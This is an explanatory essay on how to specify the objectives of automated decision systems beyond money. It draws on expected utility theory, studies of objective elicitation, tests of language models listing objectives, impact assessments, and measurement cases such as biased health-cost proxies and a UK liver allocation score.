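# Utilities beyond monetary value: choosing what an automated decision-maker should weigh

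## Why money is not enough: utility and the outcomes of a decision

A decision system is software that chooses or recommends actions, from a scheduling program to an AI agent. To choose, it ranks the possible results of each action using numbers that a person supplied, either one by one or through a formula. Very often those numbers measure only money, because prices and wages are already recorded in the accounts and effects such as lost sleep are not. How to choose better numbers is an old question in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences should combine to guide a choice. It is now a practical question for anyone who writes a decision system's objective, which is the formula, reward or written instruction that the system pursues. The designer is whoever decides what that objective should be.

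Imagine a parcel company whose dispatch program must choose one of three delivery plans for the coming year. All the figures are invented.

| Plan | Yearly cost | Expected serious injuries | Homes disturbed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.0m | 4 | 3,000 |
| B | $2.3m | 2 | 1,500 |
| C | $2.8m | 1 | 500 |

The company has told the program to minimise cost, so the program picks Plan A. It would still pick A if that plan injured forty people a year, because the calculation doesn't include the last two columns. Plan B costs $300,000 more, but on average it would cause two fewer serious injuries and disturb 1,500 fewer homes. The company hasn't yet given any weight to injuries or noise, and whether Plan B is worth the extra money depends on those weights.

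### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is everything that results from an action and that someone has reason to care about. Cost, injuries and noise are factors, the ways one outcome can be better or worse than another. None of the three plans has a certain outcome. "Four expected injuries" is an average over possible years, some with no injuries and some with nine, so a company that adopts plan A is choosing what decision theorists call a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

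The standard way to rank lotteries is by expected utility, which is calculated by giving each outcome a number for how good it is, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. The distances between the numbers matter as well as their order, as an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose that staying dry without an umbrella scores 10, staying dry with one scores 5, and getting wet scores 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A designer who has only ranked the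 outcomes therefore still needs to decide how much better each one is than the next.

### Reading a utility off a gamble

People are bad at reporting by introspection how much they prefer one outcome to another. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that we ask them about gambles instead, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, Bangkok in the middle and Amsterdam worst. This person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. They take the lottery if Cardiff is nearly certain, and Bangkok if Cardiff is very unlikely. At some probability in between, they do not mind which they get. If that probability is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff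 at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. If that probability were 1/10 instead, Bangkok would be only slightly better than Amsterdam.

A parcel company could do the same with the best and worst years it can foresee. Its managers would compare an ordinary year with a gamble that leads to either the best year or the worst. They would have to say how high the chance of the worst year could be before they preferred the ordinary one. The question is uncomfortable, but they can write down their answer and others can dispute it.

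The method works only if the preferences hang together. The computer scientists Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the lectures for their artificial intelligence textbook, give six conditions, or axioms, that are enough:

- Completeness: of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. (People who must act end up choosing anyway, though some philosophers doubt that every pair can be compared.)
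- Transitivity: if the first outcome is at least as good as the second, and the second is better than the third, then the first is better than the third.
- Monotonicity: a larger chance of the better of two outcomes is preferable to a smaller chance.
- Continuity: for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as having it for sure.
- Decomposability: only the final outcomes and their overall probabilities matter, and not how many draws it takes to reach them. Poole and Mackworth gloss this as "no fun in gambling".
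- Substitutability: replacing one prize in a lottery with an equally good prize leaves the lottery equally good.

The usual defence of transitivity is that a trader could repeatedly take money from anyone who violated it. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff will pay a little for each swap and end up back at the start with less money. Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Hardly anyone would say they accept a chance of death for $10, but the same people will accept one by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they dropped.

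Given the six axioms, the rest takes a few lines. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a point of indifference between the best and the worst; call that probability u. Substitutability and monotonicity together guarantee that better outcomes have a higher u. Now take a lottery that gives the first outcome with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. Replace each outcome with its own equally good gamble between best and worst, which substitutability allows. Then collapse the whole construction into one gamble, which decomposability allows. In that single gamble the chance of the best outcome is

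p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ

and this is both the utility of the lottery, by definition, and the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Anyone who accepts the axioms has therefore already accepted ranking by expected utility. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and every choice stays as it was.

People do not always follow the axioms. Maurice Allais, a French economist, published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under both options, many people prefer the second. Under the axioms, this change should make no difference because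 it is the same for both options.

Some theorists respond by giving up an axiom. Lara Buchak's 2013 theory, for example, adds a separate function for a person's attitude to risk. Others reply that the problem's outcomes are badly described. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, and the regret is part of the outcome. The second reply is more useful to a designer because it treats an odd-looking preference as a sign that something is missing from the description of the outcome. But if redescription is always allowed, no preference could ever break the axioms, so they would no longer test anything.

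### Two gaps between money and utility

Most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a coin toss for two million or nothing, even though the two are worth the same amount of money on average. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting two million has a utility of 1, the coin toss has a utility of 1/2, so for these people the sure million must have a utility above 1/2. The first million matters more to them than the second. Economists call it risk aversion when someone prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout.

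The idea goes back to a 1738 Latin paper by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). In one example, a very poor man has a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli argued that the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, because the ticket's utility depends on each person's circumstances. He supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. He applied this rule to a merchant with goods at sea that will sell for 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the average loss is 500 rubles. The insurer charges 800, so a merchant who considered only the average amount of money would never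 buy the policy. By Bernoulli's rule, the merchant should buy it only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should sell it only if he has at least 14,243 rubles.

Bernoulli also saw that the correction stops mattering when the stakes are tiny compared with a person's wealth, because the utility curve is then almost a straight line and it is enough to compare average amounts of money. A large parcel company, for example, can treat every dollar as worth about the same in most of its daily decisions.

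Changing the shape of the utility curve for money does not help the dispatch program, because plan A still beats B and C as long as a lower cost is better. The program leaves out injuries and disturbed sleep, which are not sums of money. Some of their effects may appear in the accounts as insurance premiums or fines, but these reflect only the company's share of the harm, and not the harm to the driver's back or the neighbours' sleep.

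### What belongs in an outcome, and whose preferences count

The axioms do not rule out a program that ignores injuries. They require only that preferences be consistent with one another, and consistent preferences can leave out nearly everything that matters. A program that minimises expected cost can compare any two plans, has no circular preferences, prefers better odds of a cheaper year, and satisfies the other three axioms as well, so it is rational in the technical sense.

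In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory, outcomes must be, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, "maximally specific in every way that matters for their evaluation". "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough, because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the description must also include the weather. Similarly, "the company spends $2.0m" is only part of the description of an outcome.

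The preferences do not have to be selfish either. A person can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer to die rather than let their child die, and expected utility theory can represent both preferences. A company can therefore include its neighbours' sleep in the objective without changing the theory.

It also matters whose preferences the program uses. Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives the example of a diagnostic program that a company sells to a doctor. Its advice might reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor, the patient or whoever pays, and these can differ a great deal. Two patients with the same symptoms may need different advice, because one will put up with pain to stay alert while another will bear a lot of discomfort to live longer. A program that recommends a treatment without asking what the patient wants is relying on someone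 else's values, and Poole and Mackworth advise suspicion of any program or person that does this.

People's choices between gambles don't show how one person's utilities compare with another's. Two travellers might give identical answers to every question about Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, even if the cities range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Someone therefore has to judge how much a driver's utilities and a resident's utilities should each count before adding them together. Many organisations would rather not discuss this. Poole and Mackworth warn that if society avoids the discussion, the tools will use someone else's utilities. In the dispatch example, those are probably the finance department's, though nobody there may ever have decided that injuries count for nothing.

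### Misspecification and value alignment

Misspecification is a difference between the stated objective and what its designers, or the people affected, want. It is one part of the value alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

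Leaving out a factor is one of the simplest ways to misspecify an objective. An objective can also include the right factors but measure one badly or weight them wrongly. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) separates flaws in the objective from two other sources of misalignment: what people are able to know about the system, and whose interests it serves. If the managers of the dispatch program care about injuries but forgot to include them, the objective fails by their own standards, and they will want to correct it. If they care only about cost, the objective matches their wishes, and the conflict is between them and the drivers and neighbours. A better formula exists in both cases, but in the second the managers have no reason of their own to adopt it.

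A bad result does not prove that the objective was wrong. Großmann points out that a well-aligned system can cause harm by accident, and that inferring misalignment from harm alone would make the term apply to every failure. Six injuries in a year under plan B could be bad luck. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, treats an omission as a possible defect in the criterion, not as a prediction of what the system will do. The defect can stay hidden for a long time. If plan C had been the cheapest, the same money-only program would have chosen it, and nobody would have had reason to examine the objective.

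## Listing the consequences that matter

The parcel company's table has columns for cost, injuries and disturbed homes. A consequence without a column cannot change the program's choice, whatever the weights, so the company has to list the consequences before it sets the weights. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who has written about this step since the 1970s, advises people to work out what they value before they compare options. He calls this value-focused thinking.

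### From the people affected to a list of ends

The list starts with the people the dispatch program affects: the drivers, the warehouse staff who load the vans, the customers, the residents along the routes, cyclists and other road users, and the company's owners. Most of these people will never use the program. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. Only doctors use it, but it also affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. Such a list could go on indefinitely, so the paper advises designers to identify the people with the most at stake early and involve them throughout the design.

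The next step is to find out what each group could gain or lose, preferably by asking its members rather than guessing. A manager can guess that residents want to sleep, but only a resident is likely to mention that the vans block the one safe place to cross the road. Each answer is recorded as a verb and its object, such as "reduce night noise" or "minimise injuries to drivers". Decision analysts call each of these an objective, in a narrower sense than the overall objective that a program pursues.

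Some of the answers will be ends and others will be means to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) call an objective fundamental if a person wants it for its own sake in the decision at hand, and a means objective if it matters because it helps to achieve something else. The same item can be either. One student wants to learn more only because it will bring a pay rise, while another enjoys knowing the subject. To tell ends from means, an analyst can keep asking why an item is important. Keeping the vans below 30 miles an hour is important because it reduces crashes, and reducing crashes is important because fewer people get hurt. Most people have no further answer, so "fewer people hurt" is an end.

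Means are still worth writing down because they suggest new options. Someone who sees "fewer crashes" on the list may propose parking sensors or a route with fewer turns across traffic. But the program should compare plans by their ends.

The last step is to check that the list is complete. It is incomplete if two plans could do equally well on every item and someone affected would still have a reason to prefer one of them. For example, if a driver would prefer one of these plans because its shifts are predictable, then predictable shifts are missing from the list.

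### Double counting and independence

Suppose half of all crashes cause one serious injury each. Plan A then leads to eight crashes and four serious injuries a year, and plan B leads to four crashes and two serious injuries. Leaving the noise aside for now, suppose the managers would pay up to $100,000 to prevent one serious injury. Plan B prevents two more than plan A, which is worth $200,000 to them, but it costs $300,000 more, so the program should choose plan A.

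Now a colleague adds "fewer crashes" to the list at $50,000 per crash, because crashes hurt people. Plan B prevents four crashes, which adds $200,000, and the total of $400,000 is more than the extra cost, so the program switches to plan B. (Plan C is too expensive either way.) The program now acts as if the managers would pay $200,000 to prevent one injury, even though nobody has changed their mind about injuries.

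Plan B may be the better plan. If the managers think $100,000 is too little, they can raise it openly. The double count raises it without anyone deciding to. Another double count could favor the other plan. For example, a list with both "less fuel" and "lower cost" counts the fuel bill twice. Crashes do cause other harm, such as dented vans and blocked roads, but if repairs are counted under cost and other people's delays are listed separately, "fewer crashes" adds nothing to the list.

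Adding up separate scores also requires what analysts call decomposability, meaning that the value of improving one factor must not depend much on the level of another. The number of crashes and the number of injuries per crash fail this test, because halving the injuries per crash is valuable if there are eight crashes a year and worthless if there are none. The company should replace the two with their product, total injuries. Decomposability depends on what people care about, so factors that are statistically correlated can still meet the requirement. Noise and injuries might both rise when the vans run at night, but the company can still score them separately if a quiet street is worth the same to residents whatever the injury count.

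A complete list does not require a long formula. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, imagine a decision with 30 objectives, of which 19 help people think of options, 8 screen out bad ones, and only 5 go into the formal comparison of the rest. Someone has considered the other 25 and chosen to leave them out of that comparison.

### How much people leave out

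People who know a decision well may still fail to list everything that matters to them. Bond and colleagues tested this in three studies of business students. The participants first wrote down every objective relevant to their choice of an MBA course or a summer internship. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The remaining ticked items were objectives that they recognised but had failed to list.

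| | Study 1: MBA course | Study 2: executive MBA course | Study 3: summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives they had listed | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their own most important objective | 10% | 35% | not ranked |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not ranked |

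In the first study, the students ranked the objectives straight after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they had thought of themselves. In the second study, people did the two tasks a week apart, which gave them time to forget which objectives were theirs. The share who had missed their own top objective was higher in this study, at 35%.

The students in the first two studies had already chosen their courses, while those in the third were looking for an internship. The researchers gave them a week to think, sent a reminder partway through, and encouraged them to consult other people. They still listed fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

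One objection to a ready-made list is that people shown thirty sensible phrases may tick many of them out of politeness or to look thorough. The third study partly tested this. When the students rated their objectives, the researchers added a decoy that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", and it scored only 2.9. So the students were not calling everything important. But the decoy was never on the list they ticked, so we don't know how many of them would have ticked it.

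The 2010 experiments are better evidence against the objection. In the largest, students added objectives to their own lists before they saw any master list, and the additions were as important to them as the originals. Most of these students had been given no suggestions, so agreement with suggestions can't explain their additions.

Laziness doesn't explain the gaps well either. If it did, the students who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, and in the first study they did not. The true gap may be larger than reported, because the researchers accepted loose matches. For example, one student counted "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers.

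Experienced executives did no better. In 1995 Keeney interviewed twelve leaders of Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had formed from about a dozen firms it had bought. He spent about an hour with each, asked follow-up questions, and sent each person a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that it described the company's aims. On average, each executive had named 14 of them, or 36%.

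Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. The people they studied were listing their own aims. A designer also has to list other people's aims, knows less about those, and will probably miss more.

### Getting more onto the list

People seem to leave out objectives because they stop too early and because they keep to one part of the problem. Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives from the 2008 studies into four groups of similar items and looked for gaps in each person's list. If people forgot at random, the students choosing an MBA course should have listed about 1.4 objectives in their weakest group and 1.8 in their strongest. They listed 0.6 and 2.6. A person who has thought of one career benefit easily thinks of another, but may never think of family life.

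The researchers then tried several remedies. In the largest experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, averaging 6.4 each, and then tried again under one of six instructions. Five of the six began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Instruction for the second try | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
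|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

Simply asking people to check their lists barely helped. Most of the gain came from telling them that they had almost certainly missed something, and setting a higher target led them to add more. The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 versus 7.28 on average), so they were not padding their lists. Including category names with the warning helped slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

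How much categories help depends on when people see them. In a smaller experiment, doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic first listed their objectives unaided and then saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On average, they listed 7.25 objectives unaided and added 4.5 after seeing the headings. Another group, who saw categories before writing anything, made longer and more specific lists than students with no help, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 relevant objectives.

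Students who started from four sample objectives did worse, missing 10.8 others on average. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, where seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. A designer who begins a workshop by writing "for example, cost and speed" on the board may therefore make it harder for participants to think of other objectives.

Bond and colleagues advise people to list the consequences on their own, try to double the list, and only then look at categories, other people's lists or a template. Members of a group should do this separately before they talk, because the first ideas they hear will influence the rest. A public agency should collect a list from each group of people affected, merge the lists, and show each group what happened to its items.

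### Asking a language model

A language model can produce twenty objectives in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) took six published studies in which professional analysts had identified the objectives for an organisation or a policy, on subjects ranging from evacuating large buildings to choosing which early-stage drugs to develop. They asked an AI model for objectives in each setting, once with a simple prompt and once with detailed guidance that told it to leave out means objectives. They scored the twelve lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties that Keeney recommends, and at least one author from each original study reviewed the scores.

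The individual objectives were mostly sound, but the lists were poor as sets. The lists had median scores of 5 or more for being understandable, being measurable, having obtainable data, and containing things that the choice could affect. They scored 2.75 for completeness and for decomposability, 3 for avoiding double counting and for including only essential items, and 2 for concision. The building evacuation lists left out the risks to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. The lists for self-driving vehicles left out speed and comfort but included "Minimize Response Time", which is a means to safety rather than an end. The detailed instructions raised only 15 of 54 scores, usually by half a point.

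Better prompting helped, though mainly by making the lists shorter. In two of the settings, Simon and Siebert gave the model techniques for thinking up objectives and then an expert's critique of its first attempt. The model then cut its lists to six items, with much less overlap. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one setting and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other.

Keeney judged the two evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create", but not fit for a proper analysis until someone had removed the means. Both judgments are believable, given how much people leave out on their own.

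All the scored lists in the main comparison came from GPT-4o Mini, a small, cheap model. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and saw broadly the same pattern, except that Gemini's lists were shorter. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would produce. The completeness scores also depend on how closely a list matches the one the analysts published, and the analysts' own lists received no scores.

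Newer research mostly tests related skills. *LAMDA* describes a workflow in which language models turn written material into an influence diagram, a chart of the decisions, uncertainties and values in a problem. The workflow identified the key factors well and led to better decisions than the same kind of model working alone, though people still had to review the diagrams. Finding factors in a text is easier than noticing one nobody has written down. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), which tries to automate another method for comparing options, points to the shortage of standard public datasets as one reason direct comparisons with experts are limited.

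Simon and Siebert suggest that people write their own list before looking at the model's, then merge the two, let the model improve the wording of individual items, and remove the overlaps themselves. Writing their own list first should still matter with a better model, because people tend to go along with a model's suggestions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents random preferences about how to run an analysis, including which outcomes to measure. Expert analysts working with those agents followed the preferences in 86% of their choices.

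### Consequences that designers tend to miss

**Effects on outsiders.** At Seagate Software, Keeney asked specifically about customers, shareholders and society. Six of the twelve executives named an objective for customers, and one named an objective for society. Models of a problem can also leave out people affected by the decision. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, note that a program for planning public transport may represent a bus as a capacity, a route and a fuel level. That model leaves out a person who lives next to the bus stop.

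**Who bears the burden.** An objective can include a harm without showing that it falls on one group, because it adds everyone's harm into a single total. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in medical scheduling. Patients often miss appointments, so clinics book extra people into some slots. Machine learning predicts which patients are least likely to come, and the scheduling program puts them in the overbooked slots, where they have to wait if everyone turns up.

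The clinic in this case has not forgotten about waiting. Samorani, in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, describes an objective that adds together, each with its own weight, the time that patients spend waiting and the time that the provider spends idle or working late. But if the patients with the highest predicted risk mostly belong to one racial group, that group gets most of the bad slots, and the sum looks the same whoever is waiting. The researchers' remedy was to add the racial gap in waiting time to the objective as something to minimise. In the abstract that The Living Library reposted, they report that this removed the gap completely, in tests on simulated and real data, with no significant increase in scheduling cost. Here the missing factor was cheap to include once someone had thought of it. (In a better-known medical case, a program used health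 spending as a stand-in for health need, and the fault was in the measure.)

**Delayed effects.** People tend to think about either the near future or the distant future and neglect the other. Bond and colleagues give the example of planning a new factory. The planners may list construction time, cost and permits but forget room to expand later. For the parcel company, a driver's bad back may take ten years to develop, and by then the driver may work for someone else.

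A list based on past records will usually leave out rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year of a depot fire that would seriously injure 40 people. The last ten years of records would then have a 95% chance of containing no such fire. Even a company that knows about the risk would add only 0.2 to its expected injuries for the year, which is easy to overlook beside plan A's four. If the managers think that forty injuries in one night are worse than forty spread over ten years, the fire needs its own entry in the list.

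**People's reactions.** Laufer and colleagues warn that a program can create feedback loops when its designers treat each decision as separate from the next. They also warn that it may serve only narrow interests when designers forget that other people have goals and make decisions too. Drivers with tighter schedules may speed or skip breaks, and residents may park across the entrance that the vans use. The overbooking system could create a feedback loop, because a patient who waited two hours last time has less reason to come back, and each missed appointment makes the system more likely to predict another.

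### Impact assessments and IEEE 7000

An impact assessment is a structured review of whom a system could affect and how. Organisations can choose from many templates. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites Microsoft's, which guides teams through a review before they release an AI product. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, makes some assessments a legal duty. Certain organisations, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, must name the groups that a high-risk system is likely to affect and the harms they could suffer.

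IEEE 7000 is a voluntary standard for designing systems with ethical concerns in mind. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published it in 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. It describes a design process and doesn't limit what a system may do. A design team describes the system and its setting, then asks stakeholders which values it could support or damage. The questions cover benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and duties. The team then ranks the values and turns them into design requirements, so that anyone can trace a requirement to the value behind it. For the dispatch program, the value "residents can sleep" might become the requirement "no deliveries on residential streets before 7 a.m."

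*RiskLens* (2026) describes several software tools that can help people list consequences. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a failure could harm each group of people, BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles, and Farsight shows developers reports of past incidents relevant to the product they are building.

A form also depends on the person who fills it in. *ECHO* (2025) warns that assessors' judgement can be biased, which may narrow the harms they consider. Research on templates has often examined whether organisations will adopt them and whether they fit the regulations, but a template could pass both tests without helping assessors find any extra consequences. The nearest controlled evidence comes from the experiments with category names, since a template is largely a set of categories. People listed more objectives when they saw the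 names after making their own lists, but seeing the names first closed none of the gaps. The parcel company would therefore do better to collect separate lists from its drivers, the residents and its managers before anyone opens the form.

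## Choosing a measure for each consequence

Once the parcel company has its list, it must decide how to record each item. "Residents can sleep" is a clear aim, but the dispatch program can't use it to compare two plans until someone chooses a measure, an observable quantity that records how well each plan achieves it. Even the numbers of injuries and disturbed homes in the company's table depend on someone's decision about what to count.

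### Natural, constructed and proxy measures

Decision analysts distinguish three types of measure. A natural measure describes the consequence itself in a unit that people already use, such as injuries per year. If no such unit exists, a team can write its own scale, which analysts call a constructed measure. For lost sleep, the company might define these levels:

- 0: Deliveries wake nobody in the home.
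- 1: They wake someone once or twice a month.
- 2: They wake someone once or twice a week.
- 3: They wake someone most nights.
- 4: They wake someone most nights, and that person has seen a doctor about it or moved out.

Two interviewers who visit the same home should arrive at the same level. But the numbers only rank the levels, so someone still has to judge how much they differ in value, for instance with the kind of gamble used to value a holiday in Bangkok.

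A proxy measure records something that tends to rise and fall with the consequence. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines it as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. Noise complaints, for example, are a proxy for lost sleep. They are easy to count, but some residents lie awake and never complain. A proxy also makes utilities harder to set. To say how bad 50 complaints are, a manager must first guess how many people lost sleep and how much, then judge how bad that is.

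### What makes a good measure

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The company could choose measures for injuries and noise that, between them, fail all five criteria.

"Serious injury" is ambiguous, because one depot might count a sprained wrist and another only a broken bone. The company could count days off work instead. That measure is clear but not comprehensive, because a driver's death would add no days to the total. Hours of safety training are not a direct measure, because training is only a means to fewer injuries. Sleep monitors in 3,000 bedrooms would measure sleep directly, but they would not be operational, because the company could never get the data. Decibels are hard for most people to understand because the scale is logarithmic.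 A noise of 60 decibels carries ten times the sound energy of one at 50, rather than a fifth more.

A measure that does well on one test often does badly on another. Serious injuries are a direct measure, but they are so rare that the company can learn little from one year's count. If injuries happen independently and at the average rates in the table, a year under plan B has about a 15% chance of bringing more injuries than a year under plan A, even though B's true rate is half as high. Near misses are much more common, so the company could tell the plans apart sooner by counting those. But near misses are a proxy, and the count depends on whether drivers are willing to report them.

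### Inferring what nobody can observe

The numbers in the column for expected serious injuries are already inferences. Managers can count last year's injuries, but they can't observe the underlying rate that a plan would produce. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the quantities that matter most in decision systems, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, can't be observed. Social scientists call these quantities constructs. Measuring a construct requires a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links the construct to things people can observe.

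Even height needs one. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If readings are as likely to be too high as too low, the average of many readings approaches the true value h. Heights stated on dating websites don't meet this condition, because men and women both exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. More data won't remove that error, and anyone who assumes that it averages out will overstate the height difference between the sexes.

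Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because it can't be observed directly. The simplest model sets it equal to income, which places a rich artist with low earnings near the bottom. Income needs a model too. The UK's Universal Credit system, which pays benefits to people on low incomes, calculated a claimant's monthly income from the wages that arrived within a one-month window. Human Rights Watch found that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught this by moving the start of the window and checking that the calculated income stayed the same.

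A measurement model can therefore fail before anyone trains a predictor or optimises anything. If the company uses complaints to measure lost sleep, a better routing algorithm will reduce complaints further, but not necessarily lost sleep.

### Health spending and health need

The best-known failure of this kind comes from American hospitals. Many health systems run care management programmes, in which nurses, social workers and community health workers give extra support to patients with complex conditions. The programmes are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial version of this software. Such tools affected millions of patients.

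The software used a patient's insurance claims from the past year, including diagnoses, procedures and medications, to predict the future cost of that patient's care. Patients with the highest predicted costs were first in line for help. Two assumptions connected cost to the programme's purpose: the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and they would also cost the most. Cost was an attractive measure because insurers already record it for everyone, whereas no database records need directly.

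The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same risk score. Their costs in the following year were about equal, so the software was doing what its developers had built it to do. But *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the 97th percentile of risk, the threshold for a place, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one can only get to $7,000 worth of appointments. Even a perfect prediction of costs would rank that patient as less in need, so making the predictions more accurate would not remove the bias.

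Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the software selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity, so that people with equal scores were equally sick, would raise the share to 46.5%. That figure shows how much the disparity mattered and is not the measured result of a new formula. The researchers also estimated that a different target, an index combining health with cost, would direct more help to Black patients.

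The new target fixes only the second assumption. The sickest patients may not be the ones who gain most from a nurse's phone calls, and neither cost nor illness measures that gain. Medical records also undercount illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, because they receive fewer diagnoses. Coots and colleagues give the example of a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a patient with diabetes, which will underestimate the risk in groups with poor access to care. Adding a blood test to the data largely solves the problem.

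The review by Coots and colleagues, in a 2025 volume, still describes predicting future expenses as a common way to choose patients for these programmes. It cites the 2019 study for this, so it is weak evidence of what hospitals use today. The review also raises similar concerns about other medical tools. An early heart-risk score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer equations cover heart failure too. Coots and colleagues conclude that developers can prevent this kind of bias, at least in some cases, by choosing more carefully what to predict.

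### A liver score that stops at five years

A measure can also record the right thing for too short a time. The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in March 2018, offers donated livers to named patients across the country. According to the British Liver Trust, the health service considered giving each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient likely to live longest afterwards, or to the patient who would gain the most extra life from it. It chose the third option, transplant benefit. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), defines this as the difference between a patient's expected survival with a particular liver and without a transplant.

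NHS Blood and Transplant scores patients for a liver transplant by subtracting their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list from their estimated five-year survival after a transplant, so the score leaves out any survival beyond the fifth year. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute this limit to convenience, because the developers had only five years of follow-up data readily available.

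They also report that, within the five years, expected survival after a transplant is about 4.5 years for most patient groups. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years alive in the next five, without one | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Gain that the score counts | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 20 | 11 |

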